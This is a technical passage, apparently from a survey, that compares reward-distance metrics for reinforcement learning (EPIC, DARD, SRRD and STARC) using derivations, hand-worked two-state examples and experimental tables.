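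The PointMaze study takes D_S and D_A from the frequencies in D, but this is not enough to meet the condition. Each state in an episode lies close to the one before it, whereas the averages pair states at random. Of the study's seven distributions, only the shuffled and independent ones draw the next state independently, and as a result they include transitions that cannot happen. The condition therefore conflicts with the practical advice to compare rewards on plausible transitions.

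The mismatch can also make opposite rewards look nearly equivalent. R1 and its negative are at distance 1. If both are changed to give a reward of 100 for the impossible transition (x, stay, y), they still rank all policies in opposite orders in this environment. But with uniform averages and D limited to the four possible moves, the EPIC distance between them is now 0.03. The value of 100 enters both canonical forms through the averages and adds nearly the same large shaping term to each, which dominates the correlation. A small distance would be defensible if D included the transition, because both rewards would make it extremely attractive wherever it was possible, but the rewards disagree completely on the moves that D does include.

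### Choosing the distributions

For D, Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Mirage suggests that these should include transitions toward which a wrong reward would draw an agent, not only those that a good or random policy visits. The most direct way to find them is to train a policy on the learned reward and add its episodes to D, but EPIC is meant to avoid that training. A mixture that switches policies within an episode takes less computation, but it can still miss errors, because any method that treats the reward as a black box can only detect errors on transitions it samples.

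D_S and D_A should also be broad, so that no single value has much influence, but a user who does not trust the reward on impossible transitions has reason to avoid giving probability to states that never occur. Limited data further constrain the choice. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* shows that missing samples can leave some shaping in place.

Reporting distances under several distributions is safer than reporting them under one. McKinney and colleagues used two, a uniform distribution over feasible transitions and the behaviour of an expert made more random to widen its coverage. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a uniform distribution over states for its toy tasks, but the states a trained expert visits for a simulated humanoid. In PointMaze, expert coverage almost completely hid how Mirage differs from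 the true reward, so a small distance on the humanoid task is weaker evidence that two rewards agree than the same distance on the toy tasks.

Even a uniform distribution depends on how someone has divided the world into states. Suppose the designer of the two-state process had split y into two copies with identical rewards, perhaps because a sensor records an irrelevant detail there. The task would be the same, but a uniform distribution would give the two copies a total probability of 2/3, instead of the 1/2 it gave y. The correlation between R1 and R3 would fall from 0.45 to exactly 0, and their EPIC distance would rise from 0.53 to 0.71.

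## Sampling next states from the dynamics (DARD)

Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a known or learned model of the environment's dynamics, to avoid EPIC's reliance on learned rewards for impossible transitions. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same in deployment. They accept that without this assumption, EPIC's stricter view is defensible.

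### The formula

As in EPIC, A is an action drawn from D_A. For a transition from s to s', let S' be the state that follows a random action in s, and S'' the state that follows a random action in s'. The canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

The average of R(s,A,S') is the expected reward for leaving s with a random action, and it uses only transitions that can happen. As in EPIC, subtracting this average and adding γ times the same average for s' cancel the shaping of R(s,a,s'). But the two averages also introduce the potentials of S' and S'', which vary with s and s'. DARD therefore needs a last term that varies with s and s' to remove them, whereas EPIC needs only a constant.

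Shaping R with a potential Φ changes the four terms as follows:

- R(s,a,s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- E[γR(s',A,S'')] changes by γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s'),
- −E[R(s,A,S')] changes by −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s),
- −E[γR(S',A,S'')] changes by −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')].

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potentials cancel. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form, even if the model of the dynamics is badly wrong.

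The last term pairs S' with S'', a state that follows s', so the transition from S' to S'' may be impossible. Drawing a next state S''' from S' instead would avoid this but leave some shaping behind. The leftover would be γ²(E[Φ(S'')] − E[Φ(S''')]), which is generally not zero because S'' follows the state the agent actually reached, while S''' follows a random alternative.

Suppose that two equally likely actions lead from s to two dead ends, u and v, where the agent stays forever, and that the potential Φ is 10 in u and 0 in v. For the move to u, the average potential of S'' is 10 and that of S''' is 5. With γ = 0.5, this leaves 1.25 on the move to u and, by the same reasoning, −1.25 on the move to v. This difference would affect a correlation. Another term could cancel the leftover, but it would leave its own leftover to cancel. Repeating this forever produces the value function of the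 random policy, which the STARC canonicalization VAL subtracts.

Wulfe and colleagues concede that the pairs in the last term are "not perfectly in-distribution", but argue that they are much closer to possible transitions than EPIC's pairs, since both states lie within a step of s or s'. DARD compares the canonical forms in the same way as EPIC.

The last term also takes the most computation. The DARD estimator combines every sampled S' with every sampled action and next state from s'. In one environment, it uses a grid of 64 actions, with eight values in each of two dimensions, so this term takes 4,096 reward evaluations per transition, or about 410 million for 100,000 transitions. EPIC takes more, 1.07 billion with batches of 32,768, but DARD's grid grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. The same spacing for an arm with seven joints would give over two million actions, before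 any pairing.

### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among randomly moving balls and is rewarded when it gets close enough to the goal. In Reacher, a robotic arm moves its tip to a target. They adapted Reacher by adding a bonus for reaching the target and lengthening the time between states, so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards. DARD needs such differences, so these changes favour it.

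They compared the true reward with five others:

- Shaped is the true reward plus a shaping term based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility equals Shaped on feasible transitions and returns random noise on all others.
- Regress is a neural network fitted to the values of Shaped on recorded transitions.
- Regress OOD ("out of distribution") is a similar network, trained on shuffled pairs of states like those that EPIC uses.
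- Pref is a network fitted to comparisons, like its namesake in the PointMaze study.

The coverage distribution came either from a policy that acts at random or from a trained expert. The tables give distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the true return of policies trained on each reward, averaged over five runs. For Bouncing Balls they are

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
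|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 642 | 601 | 12.2 |
| Regress OOD | 12.3 | 9.63 | 14.4 | 6.20 | 11.9 |
| Regress | 28.4 | 12.7 | 690 | 613 | 12.0 |
| Pref | 110 | 60.0 | 697 | 650 | 10.8 |

and for Reacher

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
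| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 529 | 221 | 83.4 |
| Regress OOD | 30.9 | 130 | 27.3 | 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Regress | 49.7 | 184 | 182 | 175 | 82.3 |
| Pref | 63.5 | 251 | 165 | 170 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls with random coverage, Regress has a distance of 28.4 under DARD and 690 under EPIC, close to the 707 of an unrelated reward. Yet policies trained on Regress do as well as those trained on Shaped. EPIC's canonicalization makes the result worse here, since the Pearson distance without canonicalization is 642.

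Regress OOD was trained on data that match the transitions EPIC evaluates, and its EPIC distance is only 14.4. The difference from Regress must come from what the network learned about impossible transitions, since the true reward, the environment and the formula are the same. The experiment's design makes this difference large, because the networks in Bouncing Balls were given input features that behave badly on such transitions, including squared distances between positions in s and s'.

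The Reacher experiment tests whether the distances predict policy performance. Policies trained on Regress return 82.3 and those trained on Pref return 32.8, yet EPIC places Pref closer to the true reward under both coverage distributions. The EPIC distances differ by only 17 and 5, with standard errors of about 4 to 11, so it is safer to conclude that EPIC does not reliably distinguish the two than that it ranks them in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, with gaps several times the standard errors.

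The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. With expert coverage in Reacher, rewards that lead to returns between 78 and 83 have DARD distances from 0 to 184. Regress is slightly further from the true reward under DARD than under EPIC. It is also further away than Regress OOD, which Wulfe and colleagues take as a sign that the mismatched pairs in the last term do some harm. The zeros for Feasibility suggest that those pairs passed its feasibility test, since noise in the last term would have raised the distance.

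A further test in Reacher covers a wider range of rewards, 128 in all, with random weights on the distance from the goal, the size of the actions and the bonus for reaching the goal. A policy was trained on each, and small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this pattern depends on the sign of the bonus, because a negative bonus teaches the agent to avoid the goal. The test is therefore weaker evidence about whether DARD can rank rewards that are all roughly right.

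### Errors in the model of the dynamics

The tables use correct or nearly correct dynamics. Reacher uses the simulator itself, and Bouncing Balls uses a model that assumes every ball moves at constant velocity. Wulfe and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the next state. Using these networks in Bouncing Balls hardly changed the distances, which were 29.0 for Regress and 108 for Pref with random coverage. DARD predicts only one step ahead, so prediction errors don't accumulate.

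The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance fell from 184 to 143 for Regress and from 251 to 210 for Pref. An expert keeps the tip of the arm near the target, where a small error in the predicted position decides whether the bonus applies. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, often ending outside the bonus area, where rewards were easier to predict correctly. The project page of Wulfe and colleagues also shows predictions diverging from the simulator when the arm moves fast.

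A wrong model can make two otherwise equivalent rewards look different by proposing impossible transitions on which they differ. It may also leave out transitions that matter. The DARD paper gives the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because its training data contain almost none. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions may then look equivalent. If the coverage distribution D includes collisions, the difference can still show up, because the first term of the formula evaluates each transition in D directly.

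### Smooth rewards and short time steps

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. That fits the results above, but Wulfe and colleagues found an environment where it does not hold. DARD is poorly suited to tasks where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, for example when a robot acts at short intervals and its reward is a smooth function such as the negative distance to a goal.

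The reason is clearest for a reward f(s) that depends only on the state the agent leaves. EPIC's canonical form is then γ times the difference between f(s') and the average of f over all states drawn from D_S. DARD's is the same, except that it averages f over the states that can follow s. If the agent moves only a little in each step, f is almost the same at all of these states, so the true reward's canonical form is close to zero everywhere. A learned reward's errors may not shrink with it. Correlation ignores scale, so the small size of the canonical form does not reduce the weight of these errors.

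PointMaze, from the EPIC study, has these features. The authors compared a regressed reward with the true one, first with the original time step and then with one five times as long. The distances are again multiplied by 1,000:

| Time step | Coverage | DARD | EPIC | No canonicalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 195 | 14.8 | 6.59 |
| Original | Expert | 480 | 34.2 | 32.1 |
| Five times longer | Random | 16.3 | 6.34 | 6.19 |
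| Five times longer | Expert | 47.5 | 25.4 | 20.2 |

Lengthening the time step reduces the DARD distance by a factor of ten or more, which supports the explanation. EPIC's usual weakness hardly matters in this task, because the true reward does not depend on the next state and the networks learn to ignore it. It is less clear that the large DARD distances are wrong. With the original time step, policies trained on the regressed reward had a return of −8.02, compared with −4.73 for the true reward, and the better returns in the EPIC paper could not be reproduced exactly. An agent also uses small differences between neighbouring states to choose its actions. Still, most users would reject a reward with a distance of 480, even though this one was fitted directly to the true reward.

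### The canonical form can leave the class

Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD's canonical form because, unlike EPIC's, it may differ from the original reward by more than shaping. Its last term does not split into one part that depends on s and another that depends on s'. They therefore leave open whether a reward and its canonical form rank policies in the same way.

The two-state example shows that they need not. The figures come from applying the formula by hand, with D_A uniform and the action that leads to S' drawn separately, as in the paper's estimator. R1 gives 1 for every arrival in y. Raising its reward for the impossible transition (x, stay, y) to 17 changes no policy's return. The average rewards for leaving x and y also stay at 0.5, because under DARD they include only possible transitions.

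The last term is affected, however. From y, "stay" leads to y, so for every move that ends in y the formula also combines "stay" and an arrival in y with the alternative start x. That is the impossible transition. The average in the last term becomes (17 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 4.5 for these moves and remains 0.5 for moves that end in x. The canonical form is

- 0 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.5 on moves that end in x,
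- 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.5 on moves that end in y.

An agent trained on this form would go to x. The altered reward and its canonical form rank all policies in opposite orders. With D uniform over the four possible moves, the DARD distance between R1 and its altered version is 1, the maximum, although the two rank policies identically. The EPIC distance is 0.79, which is also wrong. With a value of 9, as used earlier for EPIC, DARD's canonical form is the same on all four moves, so the correlation is undefined.

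Skalse and colleagues also object that applying the canonicalization twice may give a different result from applying it once, as it does here. Under the altered reward, arriving in y is worth 1 more than arriving in x. After one application it is worth 1 less, after two it is worth 3 less, and each further application subtracts another 2.

Their main theoretical concern is regret, the return lost under one reward by following a policy chosen with another. The EPIC paper proves an upper bound on regret for optimal policies, but Wulfe and colleagues do not prove one for DARD. Skalse and colleagues note that leaving the class does not by itself rule out a bound, but they suspect that some pairs of rewards have a small distance and unlimited regret. In the two-state example, if D covers only possible transitions, the altered reward is at DARD distance 0 from the negative of R1, which ranks all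 policies in reverse. This rules out any bound on regret relative to the range of achievable returns. If D also includes (x, stay, y), the distance is no longer 0, and the example does not show whether such a bound exists.

The two-state process is an extreme case because half of the pairs in the last term are impossible and there is no notion of distance between transitions. When an agent moves smoothly through space, the pairs in the last term are short moves that resemble real ones, so a network's values for them may be nearly right. DARD depends on this resemblance, but the formula does not guarantee it.

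### The three-state cycle

In Proposition 8 of the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues give their own example of impossible transitions affecting DARD. The environment has three states and two actions, and both actions lead from the first state to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. Two rewards, called P and Q here, are 0 on all these transitions. On impossible transitions, P is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and Q is the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under both rewards, so the correct distance between them is 0.

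With γ = 0.9 and uniform action probabilities, the two averages for leaving s and s' are always 0. On a possible transition, the last term is 0 as well, because S' and S'' are then consecutive states in the cycle. On an impossible one, S' and S'' are not consecutive, and the last term subtracts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The canonical forms are therefore

| Transition | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, either action | 0 | 0 |
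| Impossible, first action | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Impossible, second action | −0.45 | 0.55 |

If D draws both states and the action independently and uniformly, a third of the transitions are possible, the correlation is −0.99 and the distance is 0.998. By the proposition, DARD is not complete, meaning that a large distance does not imply any regret. The table also confirms another of the criticisms, since the average of each canonical form is about 0.03 instead of 0. The L2 formula for EPIC therefore needs a correction to apply to DARD.

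This counterexample needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with such a distribution, but Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and take theirs from recorded behaviour. On recorded transitions, both canonical forms would be 0, so the correlation would be undefined. The objection still holds in general, because the altered R1 has the same problem when D contains only possible transitions.

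DARD also uses the dynamics less than it could, because it removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. If two rewards differ by redistribution, their expected rewards for leaving s and s' are equal, but the first term still depends on the particular next state, so the distance between the two rewards is generally positive. Skalse and colleagues consider STARC a better way to use the dynamics, and in their tests on small random environments, DARD tracked regret barely better than EPIC.

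### Where DARD remains useful

DARD is best suited to comparing learned rewards in a physical environment whose dynamics are well known and stable, and where neighbouring transitions have distinct rewards. One of the two applications Wulfe and colleagues suggest is choosing among algorithms that infer rewards from demonstrations when experts can label only a few examples by hand. The user fits a reference reward to those labels and picks the algorithm whose reward is closest to it under DARD.

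The second is checking a reward function that a deployed system regularly relearns from new data. A small distance from the previous, trusted version supports releasing the new one, and a large distance is a reason to look more closely at the cases where they differ. A misleadingly small distance is the worse mistake, because a changed reward could then be released without inspection. The comparison data should therefore include collisions and other rare events that the dynamics model is likely to miss.

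## Data that cover few transitions (SRRD)

EPIC and DARD remove shaping by averaging rewards over many transitions, including some that the data may not contain. This works only if the user can obtain a reward for each transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* examines what goes wrong when the user has rewards only for recorded transitions, and proposes a canonicalization for such data, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD).

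### What the estimates need

For each of N_V transitions from s to s', Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC's two averages from a second batch of N_M state-action pairs. Each pair supplies an action and a next state, so each transition takes 2N_M reward evaluations. Wulfe and colleagues' DARD, with K actions and one predicted next state for each, takes 2K evaluations for its two averages and another K² for its last term.

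Both procedures assume that the reward function can be evaluated for any transition. A neural network returns a number for every transition, even if the number is wrong, whereas logged data may contain rewards only for the steps that someone took. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent with four actions that moves one cell at a time can make at most about 400 different transitions. Even when every transition is possible, a small number of episodes will miss most of them.

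The SRRD paper applies the EPIC and DARD estimates to such data by leaving out the missing rewards but still dividing by the full number of combinations. This is the same as setting every missing reward to zero.

### How some of the shaping survives

Suppose first that no rewards are missing, but that S and S' in EPIC's formula have different distributions. Let F be the average of Φ(S) and F' the average of Φ(S'). Shaping the reward changes the four terms as follows:

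- R(s,a,s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γE[R(s',A,S')] changes by γ²F' − γΦ(s'),
- −E[R(s,A,S')] changes by −γF' + Φ(s),
- −γE[R(S,A,S')] changes by −γ²F' + γF.

The sum is γF − γF', or γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]. This residual shaping adds the same constant to the canonical form on every transition, so it does not affect the correlation or the distance.

Missing transitions do more damage because the average for s and the average for s' then cover different next states. In the two-state example, suppose that the agent never left y, so the data contain the moves xx, xy and yy but not yx. Treat a reward as one number per move, ignoring the action. On the recorded moves, R1 is (0, 1, 1) and its shaped version R2 is (0, 3, −1). With the missing reward set to zero, the average reward for leaving y is 0.5 under R1 and −0.5 under R2. Without the constant last term, the canonical forms are

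- (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75) for R1,
- (−0.75, 1.25, −0.75) for R2.

They differ by −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so the residual is no longer constant. With equal weight on the three moves, the EPIC distance between these equivalent rewards is 0.5 instead of 0.

Dividing by the number of recorded moves reduces the distance to 0.25 but does not solve the problem. Apart from a constant, the residual is γ² times the average potential of the next states of s' minus γ times the average potential of the next states of s. It depends on the move because these averages differ between states. The recorded next states of x are x and y, with an average potential of 2, while the only recorded next state of y is y itself, with a potential of 4.

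A simulation in the SRRD paper shows how the error grows as more transitions go missing. It has eight states, one action and a reward of 1 everywhere, so the correct canonical value is 0. The simulation shaped this reward with random potentials of magnitude up to 20 and used EPIC to canonicalize one transition, repeating both steps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the canonicalized value was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

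### The SRRD formula

SRRD takes from DARD the idea of giving s and s' their own sets of next states, and from EPIC the idea of averaging over the whole sample. It uses six sets of states:

- S₁ contains the next states of s',
- S₂ contains the next states of s, except those that end an episode,
- S₃ contains the states in which any recorded transition starts,
- S₄ contains the next states of S₃,
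- S₅ contains the next states of S₁,
- S₆ contains the next states of S₂.

The canonical form is the sum of eight terms. In the table, R(S₁,A,S₅) stands for the average reward from S₁ to S₅ over the sampled actions, Φ₁ for the average potential in S₁, and so on.

| Term | Change when Φ shapes the reward |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s',A,S₁) | γ²Φ₁ − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s,A,S₂) | Φ(s) − γΦ₂ |
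| −γR(S₃,A,S₄) | γΦ₃ − γ²Φ₄ |
| γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) | γ³Φ₅ − γ²Φ₁ |
| −γR(S₂,A,S₆) | γΦ₂ − γ²Φ₆ |
| γR(S₃,A,S₆) | γ²Φ₆ − γΦ₃ |
| −γ²R(S₄,A,S₅) | γ²Φ₄ − γ³Φ₅ |

The first four terms remove the potentials of s and s' but leave those of S₁ to S₄. The other four terms remove these, and the potentials of S₅ and S₆ cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs. SRRD then compares canonical forms by Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

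Six of the eight terms use only transitions from a state to one of its next states, which the data are likely to contain. The last two, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, pair states where the second may never follow the first. Some of these pairs are always available, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄. This is why S₂ excludes final states, where no transition starts.

I applied SRRD by hand to the three recorded moves, again without the constant term, and got (−0.25, 1, 0.5) for R1 and (−0.75, 0.5, 0) for R2. These differ by 0.5 on every move, so the distance is 0, compared with 0.09 for DARD. The example suits SRRD because the missing move affects only the constant term and averages that cancel each other, which is seldom the case in larger data sets.

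### What the invariance claims assume

The paper proves that SRRD removes all shaping if the full reward function is available. For estimates from data, the proof requires a reward for every combination of start state, action and next state in each average. Data from an agent that can only move to neighbouring cells cannot meet this condition, because most pairs of a state in S₃ and a state in S₆ are too far apart for a single move. For data that cover few transitions, the setting SRRD was designed for, the paper therefore claims only that less shaping remains.

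They support this claim with a theorem that bounds the relative shaping error. This error is the part of the residual that varies between transitions, divided by a bound on the size of the unshaped canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward in the sample, the error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The theorem assumes that almost no transitions from a state to its own next states are missing.

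The ranking of these bounds is weak evidence. In the worst case, the proof bounds the residual by 2M for all three methods. The bound on the canonical reward is Z times the number of remaining terms, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. SRRD has the lowest of the ranked bounds only because it has the most terms. The authors acknowledge that the measure may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

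The residuals themselves are a better argument for SRRD. In the worst case, they are, apart from constants,

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for EPIC, which is the whole of the original shaping,
- γ² times the average potential one step after s', minus γ times the average one step after s, for DARD,
- γ³ times the average potential two steps after s', minus γ² times the average two steps after s, for SRRD.

The paper's main sparsity experiment uses γ = 0.7, which makes SRRD's factors about half of EPIC's. Averaging over more states also tends to even out the potentials. The authors describe how to add further terms, with each round reducing the residual by another factor of γ, but they stop here because of the computation involved.

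SRRD also avoids one of DARD's faults when S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and no states end an episode. Its added terms split into a part that depends on s and a part that depends on s'. Under these conditions, the two parts form a shaping term, so the canonical form stays in the class of the original reward. In real episodes, the distributions differ slightly, because the first state may never occur as a next state and the last state never starts a transition. In the two-state example, raising R1's reward for the impossible transition (x, stay, y) to 17 produced a distance of 0.79 under EPIC and 1 under DARD, but the distance is 0 under the exact SRRD formula. A random action leads from either state to x or y with equal probability, so the impossible transition adds the same amount to every move.

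### Tests with known equivalent rewards

The main sparsity experiment uses two 20-by-20 grids, a plain gridworld and a version of Bouncing Balls. It measures the distance between a generated reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be 0. The shaping is one to five times as large as the reward, and each of the two rewards is sampled separately using between 1 and 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. The experiment compares SRRD with EPIC, DARD and the Pearson distance without canonicalization, averaging 200 trials at each number of episodes.

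When one step in ten could jump to any state, SRRD approached 0 at lower coverage than DARD. DARD generally did better than EPIC, and all three generally did better than no canonicalization. EPIC and DARD improved as coverage grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, SRRD still did clearly better than the others, and EPIC did little better than no canonicalization. In the plain gridworld, these restrictions leave 1,600 of 640,000 conceivable transitions, or 0.25%.

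Part of EPIC's error comes from treating missing rewards as zero. In a further test, dividing by the number of rewards actually found generally improved the estimates. SRRD still performed best, especially at coverage of 20% or less.

A test in a 15-by-15 grid gives a less favourable picture. The authors used AIRL, the adversarial method from the PointMaze study, to learn a reward from an agent that tended to move diagonally, and compared shaped samples of it. Four policies supplied the samples, and coverage here is the share of possible transitions:

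| Sampling policy | Coverage, 50 episodes | SRRD distance | Coverage, 100 episodes | SRRD distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33.2% | 0.62 | 43.4% | 0.60 |
| Diagonal | 56.9% | 0.57 | 74.6% | 0.56 |
| Towards the top | 11.9% | 0.64 | 14.3% | 0.63 |
| Towards the left | 10.9% | 0.62 | 13.0% | 0.62 |

EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70. With all possible transitions, the SRRD distance was about 0.58, the paper's benchmark for the other values. But the samples differ only by shaping, so the correct distance is 0. A distance of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33. More data would not help, because the transitions still missing are impossible. A user with such a distance could not tell whether it came from leftover shaping or from a real difference between the rewards.

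### Recognizing agents by their rewards

The other main experiment tests whether the distances can identify which agent, or kind of agent, a reward came from. The authors collected sets of episodes from different agents and derived a reward from each set. They specified some rewards by hand and learned the others with three algorithms: AIRL, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and a method (PTIRL) that makes one agent's episodes score higher than those of other agents. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gave each test reward the most common label among the training rewards closest to it. The discount factor was unknown, so the authors chose it by classification accuracy on the training data.

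The seven domains include two games, simulated drone combat, robot demonstrations (Robomimic) and hospital records (MIMIC-IV), where the classes are groups of diseases. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the four kinds of reward:

| Domain | Classes | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 10 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 10 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
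| Drone Combat | 10 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 10 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic | 3 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | 5 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD was the most accurate method in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward. Its lead over EPIC was statistically significant in 22 combinations, and its lead over DARD in 24. Its average gain over the better of these two was modest, at about 5 percentage points for the hand-specified rewards, some of which the authors had deliberately shaped, and about 3 for the learned ones. In the hospital data, always choosing the largest group would already be right for 46% of patients.

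High accuracy also does not prove that SRRD removes shaping. SRRD takes its state sets from the agent's own episodes, so the canonical form may contain information about where the agent went. That information would help identify the agent even if much of the shaping remained.

### Where SRRD gains nothing, and what it costs

If the data contain every transition and all the state sets are the same, EPIC, DARD and SRRD have identical canonical forms, so SRRD's extra terms serve no purpose. SRRD also loses its advantage when rewards differ by more than shaping. In an experiment that added random noise of up to five times the largest reward to the shaped reward, all three methods did about as badly as no canonicalization.

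Missing rewards can also be predicted from the recorded ones. In Bouncing Balls, linear regression generally improved all three distances when the reward was a polynomial in the state and action features. For sinusoidal and random rewards, the predictions were poor, and estimates made without regression tended to be better. With regression, SRRD did best of the three because it relies less on the predicted values.

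Computation grows with N_V × N_M² for SRRD and DARD, but with N_V × N_M for EPIC when N_V is at least N_M. With both batches at 4,096, the size of the quick EPIC run on PointMass, N_V × N_M is 17 million and N_V × N_M² is 69 billion. SRRD has four N_V × N_M² terms and DARD has one. The actual counts are lower when states have few next states, but S₃ and S₄ always span the whole sample.

SRRD also requires states that recur in the data. In a continuous environment, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so most states would have only one recorded next state. In domains such as Robomimic and StarCraft II, similar states and actions are therefore grouped before the distances are computed. The choice of grouping can also change the result, as splitting a state in two did for EPIC.

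## Subtracting a value function (STARC)

Repeating DARD's correction forever would produce a value function. Skalse and colleagues' Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics are a family of distances built on canonicalizations that remove both shaping and S'-redistribution. The easiest of these canonicalizations to compute subtracts a value function directly.

### What the definition requires

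A STARC canonicalization c must be linear, keep each reward within its class, and give two rewards the same form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. EPIC's rule meets the first two requirements, but it gives different canonical forms to rewards that differ by redistribution. DARD's rule has the same problem and can also leave the class, as the altered version of R1 showed. No useful linear function can remove positive scaling, since c(2R) must equal 2c(R), so the definition leaves scaling to the normalization step.

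### Value-adjusted levelling

The canonicalization that Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling (VAL) takes four steps:

1. Fix a policy π, the same one for all the rewards under comparison.
2. Compute its value function V^π under the reward R.
3. Shape R with V^π as the potential, which gives R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s).
4. Average the result over the next states that can follow s and a, with the probabilities that the environment gives them.

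In one line,

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') − V^π(s)],

where S' follows the transition function. The right-hand side does not contain s', so all transitions with the same state and action get the same number.

The proof that VAL removes shaping is shorter than the one for EPIC. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers every policy's value function by Φ, as the first section showed. The three terms inside the average then change by γΦ(S') − Φ(s), −γΦ(S') and +Φ(s), and these changes add up to zero. The proof holds for any Φ and needs no assumption about how the next states are distributed.

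The first term of the formula is the expected reward of each state and action, and V^π depends on the reward only through these expected rewards. Redistribution leaves them unchanged, so it doesn't change the result of the formula.

The function c also meets the remaining conditions. V^π is a sum of rewards weighted by how often π makes each transition, so it is linear in R, which makes c linear too. Steps 3 and 4 are a shaping and a redistribution, so c(R) stays in the class of R. Two rewards with the same canonical form are in the same class, because shaping and redistribution can turn the first into that form and that form into the second.

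### The result is an advantage function

The average of R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') over next states S' is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Subtracting V^π(s), the expected return of following π from s, gives the advantage of a, which is how much better a is than π's usual behaviour. VAL therefore replaces a reward function with the advantage function of the fixed policy π.

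Under the canonical reward, π earns an average of zero in every state, and the expected return of any other policy is the amount by which its expected return exceeds π's under the original reward. The canonical reward is the only member of the class that both does not depend on the next state and averages zero over π's actions in every state.

The table shows the canonical form for three choices of π in the two-state example. R1 and its shaped version R2 give the same result in each case. "Best" is the policy that is optimal under both rewards, which switches in x and stays in y. The figures for this process, here and below, come from applying the formulas by hand.

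| Move | R1 | R2 | π uniform | π always stays | π best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| xy | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| yx | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| yy | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the uniform policy, V^π is 1 in both states under R1. Under R2 it is 1 in x and −3 in y. The drop of 4 in y equals the potential that separates the two rewards. The column for the always-stay policy is the form built by hand in the first section, where staying earned nothing. The column for the best policy shows the return lost by deviating once, which is 1 in either state.

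The choice of π affects distances between rewards that are not equivalent. R3, which gives 1 only for the move from x to y, is at distance 0.53 from R1 when π is the uniform policy, 0.38 when it is the policy that always stays, and 0.71 when it is the best policy. These distances weight the four moves equally and use half the L2 distance, as EPIC does. The minimum-norm canonicalization avoids this choice because it needs no policy.

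Using each reward's own optimal policy instead of a fixed π would still give equivalent rewards the same form, but the rule would no longer be linear. The negative of R1 would have the form (0, −1, 0, −1), which is not the negative of R1's form, (−1, 0, −1, 0). The distance between these opposite rewards would be 0.71 instead of the maximum of 1.

### EPIC as the same subtraction in an imaginary environment

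As shown earlier, EPIC's potential is also a value function, but for an imaginary environment where every action leads to a random state drawn from D_S. EPIC is therefore VAL without the fourth step, applied in this environment with a policy that draws its actions from D_A.

EPIC could not take the fourth step, averaging over next states, in its imaginary environment. Actions there don't affect where the agent goes, so a reward such as R1, which depends only on where a move ends, makes all policies equally good. Averaging would turn R1's canonical form into zero everywhere. Without the average, EPIC keeps the differences between next states that matter in other environments, but also keeps differences that don't matter in the real one.

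### A reward for something that never happens

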